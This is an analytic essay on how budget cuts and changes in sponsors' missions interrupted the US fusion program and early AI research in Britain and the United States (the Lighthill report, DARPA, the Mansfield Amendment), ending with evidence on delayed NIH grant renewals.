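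In 1979 a House committee asked the Department of Energy for two schedules for a demonstration fusion plant. A plant in 1995 would have cost $12.1 billion and one in 2000 would have cost $11.9 billion, both in 1981 dollars. The faster schedule needed more than $1 billion in some years, while the slower one peaked at $700 million a year. Rowberg thinks these high yearly sums were probably the main reason the government again did not accelerate the program.

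The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which President Carter signed on October 7, 1980, set target dates of 1990 for an engineering test device and 2000 for a demonstration reactor. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) describes it as a "$20 billion, 20-year" effort. The act authorized the work but did not fund it. From fiscal 1981 to fiscal 2000, Congress provided $6.8 billion, about a third of the $20 billion, without adjusting for inflation.

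The Reagan administration at first sought more money for fusion. It wanted private companies to pay for technologies close to the market and the government to pay for long-term research, which included fusion. In its first budget, it requested $460 million for fusion, up from $396 million the year before, while the request for renewable energy fell from $654 million to $242 million. By 1984 fusion's distance from the market had become a disadvantage, and the House Appropriations Committee expressed concern at statements from the U.S. Department of Energy that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years away. Oil prices had also fallen. The department's *Magnetic Fusion Program Plan* (1985) opens by explaining that changes in energy and economic circumstances had forced some priorities to change.

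### The machine that never ran

The Mirror Fusion Test Facility, or MFTF-B, at the Livermore laboratory in California was the main American alternative to the tokamak. A mirror machine holds plasma in a straight tube, with stronger magnetic fields at both ends that reflect most of the particles back toward the middle. The government spent about $400 million on MFTF-B, but the Department of Energy mothballed the finished machine in 1986 without running an experiment.

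Lack of money was the immediate cause of MFTF-B's shutdown. The administration's request for fusion had dropped from $483 million for fiscal 1985 to $390 million for fiscal 1986, and Conn writes that the program could not pay to operate both MFTF-B and TFTR. The department also had a scientific reason to choose TFTR, a tokamak, because smaller mirror machines had performed below expectations. But it had already paid for both machines, and by shutting down MFTF-B it lost the experiment that would have shown whether a large mirror machine could do better than the small ones. With the budget of the late 1970s it could probably have run both, so the shutdown was an interruption even if the mirror design would have failed in the end.

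### Two designs and a working tokamak

TFTR's designers aimed for breakeven, so the natural next step was a machine that could reach ignition. Congress first told the Department of Energy to wait for a firmer scientific base. It then funded preliminary work on the Compact Ignition Tokamak, but in 1988 it refused all the money requested for construction, citing the budget. A national team centered at Princeton worked on successive versions of the machine for about eight years.

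In 1990 a committee under Guyford Stever, a former presidential science adviser, recommended building the ignition machine and roughly doubling the fusion budget, to $620 million by fiscal 1996. The House and the Senate each approved the full request of $325 million for fiscal 1991, but the final bill provided only $275 million, down from $331 million the year before. Congress was trying to control the deficit, and a recession then kept budgets tight. The department cancelled the ignition project, by then called the Burning Plasma Experiment. The program also gave up ZT-H, a machine under construction at Los Alamos that would have been the largest American experiment outside the tokamak line. Writing in 2004, Dean thought the Burning Plasma Experiment would probably have achieved ignition by then if it had been built.

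To save money, managers concentrated on the tokamak and on ITER, the international reactor project. This kept the main line of research going but made the program easier to attack, since critics could argue that it had committed to a single design too early. Its plans were also expensive. Princeton wanted to follow TFTR with the Tokamak Physics Experiment (TPX), which would cost about $1 billion, and the United States would pay a share of ITER's cost of around $10 billion.

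Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994 and set out to balance the budget. They looked for programs that would need more money later, which people in Washington called "mortgages on the future," and fusion had two. In the summer of 1995, a House bill offered fusion $229.1 million, against a request of $366.1 million. While the bill was on the floor, the President's science advisers released a review of the program by a nine-member panel that Conn co-chaired. The panel's conclusions were unanimous, AIP reported. Fusion's final budget was $244 million. Rowberg calls this a 40 percent cut in his text, but by his table it was 33 percent below the request and 34 percent below the previous year.

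TPX ended in fiscal 1996. It would have held a plasma in a steady state, as a power plant must. TFTR could not do this because it was designed for pulses of a few seconds. Princeton began work on a much smaller machine to replace TPX, the National Spherical Tokamak Experiment, according to AIP. TFTR shut down in 1997 on instructions from Congress, after running for more than ten years and producing over 10 million watts of fusion power. A second presidential panel said that year that the closure was premature and blamed it on the budget.

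Congress also told the department to turn fusion from an energy program into a science program. The advisers who drew up the new strategy dropped the 2025 target date for a demonstration reactor. From then on, the White House budget office judged fusion by the quality of its science, as it did high-energy physics. The change made the program easier to defend at $230 million a year, because nobody could accuse it of missing a deadline, but it also removed the argument for funding a larger one.

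### Leaving ITER and coming back

ITER grew out of the 1985 summit in Geneva, where Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that their countries should work together on fusion. The United States, Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union (later Russia) designed a reactor that none of them wanted to pay for alone. For a few years the agreement protected the American program, because a president had made a public promise to other governments.

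The protection ended when ITER's engineering design was due for completion in July 1998 and the partners could not agree to build it. Congress told the Department of Energy to leave the project and provided only enough money to close out its obligations. The House Appropriations Committee explained that it doubted the other partners could meet their commitments and was not sure that the tokamak was the best design. Physicists had also raised doubts about ITER's performance, based on American advances in theory. "Turbulence May Sink Titanic Reactor," an article by James Glanz, appeared in *Science* in December 1996.

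Congress had added to the uncertainty it complained about. Foreign governments deciding in 1998 whether to commit billions to ITER had just seen the United States cut its fusion budget by a third and close its largest tokamak. Each side could reasonably wait for the other to commit first. The Senate had created a similar deadlock in 1993, when its appropriations committee warned that money spent on TPX might be lost unless other countries committed to building ITER.

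When the United States left ITER, it lost its part in shaping the reactor and gave up its only remaining path to a burning plasma, in which fusion reactions supply most of the heat. Japan, Europe and Russia continued without it. The United States rejoined in 2003, but its commitment still depended on each year's appropriation, and for fiscal 2008 Congress withheld nearly all of the money the administration had requested for ITER.

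ITER took about 30 percent of the federal fusion energy budget from fiscal 2020 to 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. That budget was $790 million in fiscal 2025, its highest level before adjusting for inflation. In 2000 dollars, that is very roughly $450 million, a little over half the 1977 peak. In November 2025 the Department of Energy announced a separate Office of Fusion as part of a reorganization, but three months later it was still unclear whether the office would take over the whole fusion energy program.

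Private investors now spend more on fusion than the government does. In an industry survey, fusion companies reported raising $2.2 billion in 2025 and nearly $9 billion over the five years to 2025. Most expected a commercially viable plant by 2035. An official at the department said in 2023 that the private sector was building the largest new fusion experiments in the country. Private investment gives fusion a second source of money for large machines, but investors can also stop investing, for example after a fall in the stock market or a few disappointing results.

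### Is fusion late because it was underfunded?

Fusion scientists often answer jokes about their missed deadlines by pointing to the 1976 plan. In a New Yorker passage reposted in Slashdot's *Can Nuclear Fusion Put the Brakes on Climate Change?*, the British physicist Steven Cowley describes actual spending as about "the maximum amount you could spend in order to never get there." Dean makes the same case more angrily in *Fifty years of U.S. fusion research*, writing that fusion had been ready for engineering development for over 20 years and blaming a "weak-willed government." Dean had chaired the committee that wrote the plan, so he was not a neutral judge.

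The figures support their claims about funding. Rowberg's table, converted into 1978 dollars, can be compared with the plan's yearly budgets for fiscal 1978 to 1990.

| | Total, 1978–1990 | In 1990 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Logic III (reactor in 1998) | $8.9 billion | $746 million |
| Logic II (reactor in about 2005) | $5.8 billion | $613 million |
| Actual appropriations | $3.4 billion | $173 million |

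The United States spent 38 percent of what the aggressive plan required and 60 percent of what the slower one did. Actual budgets kept pace with Logic II only in the first two years. The budget shrank, although the plan called for it to grow as the machines got bigger. The target date depended on funding that fusion scientists did not receive, so it is unfair to blame them for missing it.

Conn argues that every large rise and fall in American fusion funding since about 1970 followed an event outside the field, and that scientific success brought small gains at best. If he is right, this shortfall does not show that the research had failed. His best evidence comes from laser fusion, a different approach in which lasers compress a small pellet of fuel. Livermore had asked since the mid-1980s for a laser powerful enough to ignite a pellet, and the government kept refusing. In 1992 President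 George H. W. Bush signed a halt to underground nuclear tests. Weapons designers had opposed the laser because they preferred to spend the money on tests, but now they needed it to check that old warheads would still work. The budget for laser fusion rose from about $200 million a year to more than $500 million, and the government built the National Ignition Facility. In 2022 it became the first facility to get more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel.

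Conn overstates his case for the 1970s. Fiscal 1974 began in July 1973, three months before the oil embargo. By then Congress, encouraged by good results from Soviet tokamaks and worried about energy supplies, had decided to give fusion more than the administration wanted. The second oil shock, in 1979, led to a new law, but the fusion budget for fiscal 1980 fell by 8 percent after inflation. Outside events also explain the size of the budget better than the choice of projects. Scientific results helped to decide which projects the program gave up when money was short, including the mirror machine and an earlier device called the theta pinch.

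Even with full funding, the reactor might not have arrived in 1998. The planners' 1998 date assumed good enough results at a 1979 review of the tokamak. If the reviewers decided to wait for more evidence before choosing the next machine, the reactor could slip to 2004 under the same plan. The plan divided the work into 21 areas, only four of which were physics. The other 17 included materials, tritium handling, maintenance and economics, and a failure in almost any of them could have delayed a power plant.

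TFTR is a more direct test because Congress did pay for it. In 1981 the House Appropriations Committee expected it to be the first major demonstration of breakeven. It produced a great deal of fusion power but never reached breakeven. Rowberg reports that the best Q achieved by any tokamak as of 2000 was about 0.6. Fusion scientists, including Conn and Dean, write of "equivalent" or approximate breakeven, a looser standard. Scientists had underestimated how fast heat would escape from the plasma. A larger budget would not have changed the physics, but it might have let them discover the problem sooner and build a bigger machine to compensate.

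Some of the critics came from inside the field. Robert Hirsch started the planning that led to the 1976 report, but by 1997 he had co-written one of the articles answered in *Commentaries on Criticisms*, a set of replies to critics of fusion. Other critics it answers doubted that such a complex machine could run reliably enough to sell electricity, or that its inner wall could withstand the heat. From outside the field, Visualizing Energy's *Is U.S. Department of Energy spending aligned with the nation's needs?* points out that the government put $27 billion into fusion between 1978 and 2023 without getting any electricity from it.

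Dean's side has a good answer to the engineering objections. The 1976 plan included a $500 million facility for testing materials and components, two experimental power reactors, and several machines to bridge the gap between TFTR and a power plant. The United States built none of these. The Department of Energy's October 2025 fusion roadmap still listed structural materials, the inner wall, tritium processing and the production of new fuel among the main unsolved problems. The unbuilt machines were meant to work on most of these problems. Their persistence shows that fusion is hard, but they would also be likely to persist if nobody had paid to solve them.

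The closest available comparison is with Europe and Japan, which approved large tokamaks in the late 1970s, at about the same time as the United States approved TFTR. Europe's Joint European Torus (JET), in England, and Japan's JT-60 were both still running in 2002, five years after TFTR closed. By 2000, the European and Japanese programs were each considerably larger than the American one. Their researchers could upgrade a machine and return to a question over many years, and JET matched TFTR's output of more than 10 million watts. But even with steadier funding, neither program produced a power plant or a tokamak that reached breakeven.

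The comparison is evidence against the idea that American budget cuts alone delayed fusion. It does not show what the aggressive plan would have achieved, because no country tried it. Europe and Japan funded one large machine each and then, like the United States, waited for ITER. If someone had built the next machines in the 1980s, researchers would probably have known by the end of the century whether a tokamak could ignite and whether its materials would last. They might also have learned that a tokamak made a poor power plant, in which case the extra money would have ended the tokamak program sooner rather than speeding up the arrival of a reactor.

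## How a critical review and a sponsor's change of mission cut AI research

AI researchers in the 1970s needed salaries and computer time rather than tunnels or magnets, so they never faced a vote on one enormous construction bill. They lost support in two other ways. In Britain, a research council with doubts about the field asked an outsider to assess it, and lost confidence in much of it after he reported. In the United States, one Defense Department agency supplied most of the field's money, and Congress narrowed the kinds of research the department could fund.

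Writers later called such slumps "AI winters," periods when funding for AI and confidence in it both fall. They usually count one in the 1970s and another from the late 1980s. The British and American slumps began for different reasons, though the label makes them sound like a single event with a single cause. Total federal spending on AI research was still rising in 1988, when the second winter is supposed to have begun.

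### Why the council asked an outsider

Donald Michie started one of Britain's two main AI groups in Edinburgh in 1963, according to the University of Edinburgh's *History of AI at Edinburgh*. The other was at Sussex. The Science Research Council, which funded university science, helped establish Michie's Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception with a large grant. By the early 1970s, the council worried that British AI research was not delivering the promised results, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025).

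The council also had a practical problem because it was receiving more and more applications for AI grants, which cut across its engineering, computing and biology committees. Edinburgh was pressing for a DEC-10, the American computer that most AI researchers in the United States used, according to the introduction to an online edition of the *Lighthill Report* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973).

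The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, the Lucasian Professor of Applied Mathematics at Cambridge, to survey the field. Lighthill was an authority on the sound that moving air makes and had no background in AI. He described his survey as the personal view of a lay person who had spent two months reading and talking to researchers. He billed the council £491.40 for 39 working days at £12.60 a day.

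The council said it wanted an unbiased view, but in *What is science for?*, the historian Jon Agar (2020) found evidence in Lighthill's papers that it had given Lighthill preliminary guidance. In February 1972 Lighthill wrote to A. H. Cook, a professor about to leave Edinburgh for a chair at Cambridge. Agar suspects that Cook could brief Lighthill with unusual frankness.

The council was asking about a quarrelsome department at Edinburgh as well as about the science. Relations there had become so bad that the university considered moving Christopher Longuet-Higgins's research group out of Michie's department. According to James Fleck's 1982 history of the field, quoted by Agar, other departments had heavy teaching loads and resented the AI researchers for their publicity and their freedom to concentrate on research.

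### The case against the bridge

Lighthill sorted AI research by its long-term purpose. Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people at specific tasks such as reading handwriting, translating languages or proving theorems. Category C used computers to model the central nervous system, including vision, memory and the use of language. Category B, which he called both the bridge and "Building Robots," lay between them. A robot, in his sense, imitated some human functions without doing a useful job in a person's place.

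Lighthill then argued that automation projects should meet the usual standards for automation, and that models of the brain should fit what biologists and psychologists observe. Work on the bridge had no comparable standard of its own, so only its benefits to automation and brain research could justify it, and he thought these had been disappointing. Without the bridge, automation belonged with computer science and control engineering, and the brain models belonged with biology and psychology, so the council would have no reason to fund AI as a single field.

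Lighthill also found disappointments in automation and brain research. He blamed the failure of theorem-proving programs on the "combinatorial explosion," the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets longer. Faster computers could not solve this problem for a program that searched blindly. With ten possible moves at each step, such a program has to consider 10 billion sequences to plan ten steps ahead, and a computer 1,000 times faster lets it plan only three steps further.

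Lighthill thought programs did better when programmers built in detailed knowledge of one subject. He praised software that worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory data. He also drew on his experience chairing the steering committee of a mapping unit, where geographical data had turned out to need quite specialized techniques. This fitted a principle that Agar finds throughout Lighthill's career, that the best research stays close to a practical problem. In 1966 Lighthill had signed a minority report on Culham, the British fusion laboratory, with Francis Jones, an electronics executive who also championed applied science.

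Lighthill's argument had a flaw in its definitions. A robot counted as automation if someone found a use for it and as brain research if it helped to explain the brain, so successful work could be moved out of the "bridge" category between the two, leaving only the failures. In December 1973 a correspondent proposed a vehicle that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory was planning for Mars as a practical example of bridge research. But Lighthill had already listed the exploration of hostile environments under automation, so under his scheme the vehicle would not have counted in favor of bridge research.

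Lighthill did acknowledge one clear success: SHRDLU, a program by the American doctoral student Terry Winograd that carried out typed English instructions about toy blocks. He praised it highly but added that "one swallow does not make a summer," and he expected the best further progress to come from studying the brain.

### The replies

The council published the survey early in 1973 with comments by four researchers. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with it. Longuet-Higgins objected only that Lighthill paid too much attention to the brain's hardware and too little to its software. He thought AI's main scientific value was that it forced people to state theories of thinking precisely enough to test. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, defended the middle category as basic research into the mechanisms of intelligent behavior, with aims of its own.

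Michie objected to the reviewer as well as the review, complaining well into the 1980s that Lighthill had been unqualified, hasty and unwilling to consult enough experts, especially abroad. Lighthill's acknowledgments name 51 people, including the leading Americans John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Nils Nilsson. But he was thanking them for published work as well as for letters and conversations, so the list does not settle how widely he consulted. Michie had the most to lose, yet Agar thinks that Lighthill must have taken his map of the field, directly or indirectly, from one Michie had drawn in a study for the council in the mid-1960s. Michie's map showed computing research as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a question mark on the bridge between them.

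McCarthy, who ran the AI laboratory at Stanford, rejected Lighthill's three categories altogether. He wrote in 1974 that if one takes them seriously, most AI researchers "lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately." He argued that the categories left no place for studying problem solving in its own right, separate from any application and from the way brains do it. This is the most damaging objection, because Lighthill's case depended on the bridge category having no purpose of its own. But it does not answer Lighthill's complaint about results, since a council that accepted McCarthy's definition could still have asked how much AI researchers had learned about problem solving in 25 years.

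In May 1973, Nilsson and ten other American researchers wrote to Flowers. In June, Lighthill defended his view against Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory in a televised debate at the Royal Institution. The council now had to weigh the views of an outsider who knew little about AI against those of experts whose careers depended on it. Needham and Longuet-Higgins were perhaps its best witnesses, since both knew the subject and still accepted most of the criticism. But Longuet-Higgins had been in conflict with Michie's department, and Flowers had chosen Needham for a group that he would chair and that included Lighthill and Sutherland but nobody from Edinburgh.

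### What changed in Britain

The introduction to the online *Lighthill Report* describes a "massive loss of confidence in AI" that affected both universities and the council and lasted almost ten years. Lighthill had criticized basic work on robots and language most harshly. His report is usually said to have ended British AI research for a decade, but according to the introduction, research continued, although nobody tried to mount another major effort until 1982. The introduction offers judgments about confidence and ambition but no figures for what the council spent before and after 1973.

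The University of Edinburgh reorganized its AI research. In 1982 Lighthill told the council's chairman that his report had let the main work in AI proceed "very satisfactorily while Michie moved to the sidelines." Michie's *Lighthill 17 years on* called the outcome a "shotgun divorce" between researchers who studied the mind and those who built useful systems from expert knowledge. Both men had reasons to tell the story as they did, but they agreed that the report had changed how the work was organized. Lighthill had judged the bridge between the two kinds of research unnecessary. Its loss did a different kind of damage from a budget cut, because researchers could keep their jobs and still lose the colleagues and shared projects that made AI a single field.

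Agar's findings suggest that the report was probably not the original cause of the cuts. The council already had doubts and gave Lighthill some idea of what it wanted to know. Another council panel was also unhappy with Edinburgh in 1972 because it thought the university's postgraduate course had too much conventional mathematics and logic and missed the essence of AI as Americans understood it. Lighthill lent the council his reputation and gave it a classification that separated the research it found easier to defend from the rest.

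Agar's other explanation, that Lighthill preferred practical research, fits the text of the survey but fits the case of Michie less well. Fleck describes Michie as the director of large projects with possible industrial uses and a founder of a company that sold software from the department. Agar asks whether Lighthill knew this or chose to disregard it. The quarrels at Edinburgh may explain the hostility to Michie's department better than any preference for practical research does.

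The policy changed in autumn 1982. In September the council, by then the Science and Engineering Research Council, held a review meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems," programs that reason from stored expertise. It accepted the findings, which became part of the Alvey program, a joint government and industry effort in advanced computing. In October, Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

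Needham had sided with Lighthill nine years earlier, so his recommendation is good evidence that support for AI had spread beyond its old supporters. It is also hard to reconcile with Lighthill's claim that Edinburgh had flourished. Lighthill was not persuaded, and replied that his critics wanted AI to "dabble in the neurosciences" at the expense of British industry, even though the neurosciences were prospering and industry was not.

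### A narrower duty for the Pentagon

American AI researchers depended even more heavily on one sponsor. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) provided most of the country's support for AI from the 1960s through the 1990s, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of federal support for computing. DARPA concentrated the money on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Carnegie Mellon University, Stanford University and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). A second tier of at least nine universities received less.

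J. C. R. Licklider, who ran DARPA's computing office in the early 1960s, believed that AI would lead to better systems for military command. He interpreted this broadly enough to include theorem proving and computer graphics. At MIT, about a third of one project's $2.3 million yearly budget went to AI, with few specific objectives. For ten to fifteen years, the leading researchers could choose problems with little thought for immediate uses.

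Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment on November 19, 1969, during the Vietnam War, as part of a defense authorization act. The amendment let the Defense Department support basic research only if it had "direct and apparent" utility to a specific military function. Its supporters were reacting to the military's dominance of American university science, not to anything that AI researchers had done. Some of the department's basic computer science programs moved to the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency.

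Lawrence Roberts became head of DARPA's computing office in the same year and gave AI a formal program with its own budget line. Managers then had to defend that line to the Pentagon, the White House and Congress, where some members asked why the military was paying for research on chess and checkers. Funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not fall much, but DARPA wanted more interim reports and more tangible results in return. This changed what researchers worked on before it reduced the number of jobs.

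SRI suffered more because it had committed heavily to robotics. From 1966 its researchers had been developing automatons to gather information in hostile environments, and they built a mobile robot called Shakey. To make it move sensibly around a room, they had to do basic research on planning, language and vision. Their planning system, STRIPS, had a lasting influence. But after DARPA's expectations changed, critics could fairly say that Shakey was far from any military use.

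Lighthill's report reached Washington while this was happening. The National Research Council credits it with prompting the Defense Department to set up a panel, the American Study Group, to assess DARPA's AI program. The panel raised some of the same doubts as Lighthill, although its members included major AI researchers. Its work informed George Heilmeier, a senior defense research official who had been a research manager at the electronics company RCA. He became DARPA's director in 1975. DARPA moved money out of robotics and toward what Fleck calls "mission-oriented direct research."

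Historians and participants disagree about how much the Lighthill report affected American research. Fleck thought it had considerably sharpened the focus of that research, but the AI researcher Saul Amarel said "it didn't affect this country." The Mansfield Amendment had been law for more than three years when the report came out, so DARPA would have been looking for military uses anyway. The report probably helped officials decide to cut robotics funding first.

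### Speech understanding and the missing second half

In 1971 Roberts started the Speech Understanding Research program to build a computer that could follow continuous speech. A National Academy of Sciences committee had advised against it. According to Roberts, the committee's chairman, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, thought no one could make a computer understand human speech.

Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 English words from any speaker. His advisory board, which included Licklider and the AI pioneer Allen Newell, proposed a much easier target of 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and planned a second five-year project to follow. The main groups were at Carnegie Mellon, SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and two companies, System Development Corporation and Bolt,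 Beranek and Newman.

Carnegie Mellon's Harpy came closest to the target and may have exceeded it. Nobody could be certain, because DARPA and the researchers had not settled the details of the test when the program began. They argued afterward about how to interpret the results, and some, including research managers at DARPA, concluded that the program had failed. SRI and System Development Corporation had built a system together that was never tested. DARPA ended the program in 1976 and did not fund the second five years.

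Licklider later said that the project "met its main objectives, but that wasn't enough to save it." He thought it lacked a conspicuously good device to demonstrate, and that it was too early to push for a working system. Other observers blamed DARPA for imposing short-term milestones on an immature field. If Licklider was right about the objectives, the cancellation was an interruption, since Roberts had planned to continue the work and his successors ended it after their standard had changed. But a manager who believed that Harpy had missed its target could have made the same decision on its merits. Because the tests are disputed, it is impossible to tell which explanation is correct.

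DARPA did not fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984. During those eight years companies continued the research, though not very steadily. James and Janet Baker had worked at Carnegie Mellon on a program called Dragon, an ancestor of Harpy. Dragon used hidden Markov models, a statistical method that infers the most likely sequence of words from a sequence of sounds. The method used neither grammar nor stored knowledge, which most AI researchers then considered essential.

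The Bakers joined IBM in 1975. Their program there recognized speech from a 1,000-word vocabulary but took about an hour to decode one sentence. They left in 1979 for a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon, which gave up speech recognition less than three years later. They founded Dragon Systems in 1982, and DARPA gave Dragon the first of several contracts in 1986. In 1997 Dragon released a program for continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

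That was more than twice as many words as Roberts had asked for, 26 years after he started the program. The long delay suggests that DARPA's managers were right not to expect a practical system in the 1970s. But the product came directly from research that DARPA had paid for and then dropped, so the approach did have a future. When the agency returned to the subject, its managers agreed on tests with researchers in advance and ran them every year. Good techniques spread quickly as a result, though critics thought the common tests narrowed the range of ideas researchers tried.

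### Strategic Computing and the cuts of 1987 and 1988

DARPA's demand for military uses eventually brought AI more money. In 1983 the agency announced the Strategic Computing program, which was to spend $1 billion over ten years. Its managers chose three applications: an assistant for Air Force pilots, a driverless land vehicle for the Army, and a system to help the Navy manage battles. Each needed fundamental advances in vision, speech or reasoning. Strategic Computing had to produce much of its science along the way, unlike the Apollo space program, which was mainly an engineering project built on established science.

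About 60 percent of the money was for industry. Of the 30 main contractors working on software or AI, more than 20 were established defense companies. The National Research Council reports federal spending on AI research with and without the program for the program's first five years, and the difference is the program's share.

| Millions of dollars | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
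| All federal AI research | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
| Strategic Computing's part | 49 | 63 | 116 | 92 | 115 |
| DARPA, basic research | 21.6 | 34.1 | 41 | 44 | 36 |
| Agencies outside defense, basic research | 12 | 16.5 | 23.5 | 26.5 | 35 |
| DARPA's share of all AI research | 73% | 71% | 71% | 70% | 68% |

Total federal spending on AI kept rising despite the cuts. Strategic Computing's AI spending fell by 21 percent in 1987 and almost recovered the next year, and DARPA's spending on basic research fell by 18 percent in 1988. Total federal spending grew by 60 percent in 1986, but by only 2 percent in 1987, which was less than inflation, and 7 percent in 1988. A laboratory that had hired people expecting another year like 1986 could be in serious trouble even while the total was rising.

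The figures also depend partly on officials' judgments about what to call basic or applied and what to count as part of Strategic Computing, and politics could influence those judgments. The series stops in 1988. DARPA's information sciences budget, which included its remaining basic AI research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, so the larger reduction in basic work may have come after the years that people usually associate with the cuts. Applied AI continued in other parts of the agency, where one program, for intelligent systems and software, received roughly $60 million in 1995.

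The commercial market fell much more sharply. Strategic Computing had attracted venture capital and corporate investment, and new companies sold expensive computers designed to run LISP, the programming language many AI researchers used. The market for these machines collapsed when cheaper general-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems and others soon did the same job.

Doubts about the software made matters worse. Many of the companies sold expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists. McCarthy called these systems "brittle" because a small change in knowledge or practice could make one useless. Contractors also struggled to meet Strategic Computing's most visible milestones, and the government's interest in high-performance computing moved toward problems such as weather modeling. Much of what people remember as the second AI winter was therefore the failure of an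 industry that grew up around DARPA's program, while DARPA was still spending over $90 million a year on AI through that program.

### One sponsor and a whole field

DARPA's opinions mattered so much because of its share of the funding. It spent $187 million on AI research in 1988, while all the agencies outside the Defense Department combined spent $45 million. If DARPA had cut its spending by a tenth, those agencies would have needed to increase theirs by 42 percent to make up the difference.

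Other funders did once offset a DARPA cut, on a smaller scale. DARPA's funding for basic research fell by $8 million in 1988, while basic research funding from outside the Defense Department rose by $8.5 million, or 32 percent, so the total barely changed. This may have been luck, since nothing in the figures indicates that anyone coordinated the two changes, and the new money did not necessarily go to the groups that had lost the old. In the 1970s, researchers who lost DARPA's support had fewer other funders to turn to.

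DARPA's influence came partly from its size, but it also paid for the laboratories that trained the next generation of AI researchers, and a few officials set its priorities. When those officials turned against robotics, a group like SRI's could not expect another sponsor of similar size to fund the work instead. If the field had been supported by ten equal funders, one skeptical director would have cut off only a tenth of the money.

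But concentrated funding had also built the field. Newell wrote in 1984 that DARPA's effort "had not been in our wildest imaginings." Before 1962, AI in the United States consisted of small projects, some funded by the Air Force and the Navy. The Rockefeller Foundation had given $7,500 to the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where researchers first set out an agenda for AI. IBM had employed some of the pioneers, but by about 1960 an internal report there opposed broad support for AI. DARPA was enthusiastic and paid for computers and large teams, which a group of more cautious funders might never have done.

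### Promises, results and duties

People who lived through these episodes often blame overpromising. Newell, Minsky and others did make bold predictions in the late 1950s and 1960s, which publicity exaggerated. In Britain the promises clearly mattered, because the council complained that researchers had not kept them. In the United States, officials who needed to impress Congress or the armed services made some of the largest promises themselves. Roberts, the sponsor, wanted a speech-understanding system with a vocabulary of 10,000 words until his scientific advisers persuaded him to accept 1,000. DARPA also set the goals of Strategic Computing, though researchers had reasons to welcome both plans.

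Poor results do not explain very well which AI research lost funding. SRI's planning research and Carnegie Mellon's speech system were among the better achievements of their time, yet DARPA withdrew from both lines of work. Disappointing results were a separate problem. Lighthill was right that progress in translation and speech recognition had been poor, and companies that bought expert systems discovered the systems' weaknesses.

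The change in the Defense Department's duties explains this better. No discovery in 1969 made AI less promising, but the Mansfield Amendment required DARPA's managers to ask whether the research had a direct military use. Shakey had little, however much its builders had learned. The amendment explains the move from basic to applied research, but it did not cause a lasting fall in total funding, since applied research later brought in far more money than the old arrangement had.

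Britain had no equivalent of the Mansfield Amendment. The Science Research Council had the same duty to support good science before and after the report, so its loss of confidence in AI was mainly a judgment of the field's merits. That judgment may still have been unfair, because the council had steered its reviewer, his categories left out what McCarthy considered the main subject of the field, and the council let one troubled department heavily influence its view of AI as a whole.

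### The work that survived

Research survived best where a second funder wanted it or someone could point to a practical use. In 1965, Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and Bruce Buchanan began work at Stanford on DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of organic molecules from chemical data. NASA provided an early grant because it was preparing to land unmanned spacecraft on other planets, and DARPA also supported the project. The work took almost ten years, and DENDRAL rivaled expert chemists on certain classes of compounds. It was the kind of specialized program that Lighthill approved of.

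MYCIN, its successor, is harder to fit into Lighthill's scheme. Stanford researchers developed it from 1972 to 1980, through most of the first AI winter, to help doctors diagnose blood infections. They kept the medical rules separate from the part of the program that reasoned with them, so others could remove the medical knowledge and use the remaining "shell" for a different subject. This was close to the kind of general method that Lighthill had doubted AI researchers could find. One review estimated that more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were in use by the late 1990s.

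Other lines of work continued elsewhere. IBM and smaller companies kept working on speech recognition, and neural network research got by on small, steady support. NASA paid for Stanford studies on predicting what pilots and flight engineers needed to know, and some of the same researchers later used similar methods at Microsoft to guess when a computer user wanted help. In Britain, automation and computer models of the brain could rely on neighboring subjects that had their own standards and budgets. General-purpose robotics had the fewest alternatives in either country because it depended on patient sponsors and had no immediate customers.

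## What an interruption does to people, equipment and results

Histories of the Super Collider, fusion and early AI record which projects lost funding, but they seldom cover what happened to the people who worked on them. Economists can now track such people at American universities. About 30 universities share records of every payment they make from research grants, and researchers at the US Census Bureau can match the people in those records to tax and census data. The best evidence comes from biomedicine, where the National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the largest federal funder and spends about $40 billion a year.

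### When a renewal arrives late

A biomedical scientist generally needs an R01, the standard NIH grant, to run an independent laboratory. The grant lasts four or five years, and scientists usually apply for renewal one to two years before the money runs out. The new money can still arrive late if Congress has not passed a budget or the agency is waiting to see what other proposals it receives later in the year.

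*Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) compared laboratories whose grant renewals came more than 30 days late with laboratories whose renewals came on time. All of them kept their grants in the end, so the comparison measures the effect of delay alone. The sample had 356 renewals (72 late) at laboratories with a single R01 and 693 (165 late) at laboratories with several.

Laboratories whose only grant was renewed late spent 52 percent less than those renewed on time over the 16 months starting three months before the old grant expired. At the lowest point they spent 96 percent less, and they took about nine months after the expiry date to catch up. In the month after expiry, they had 87 percent fewer people on their grant payroll. Laboratories with several grants had 22 percent fewer, and their total spending stayed steady. Purchases from suppliers, which include equipment, recovered more slowly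 than salaries.

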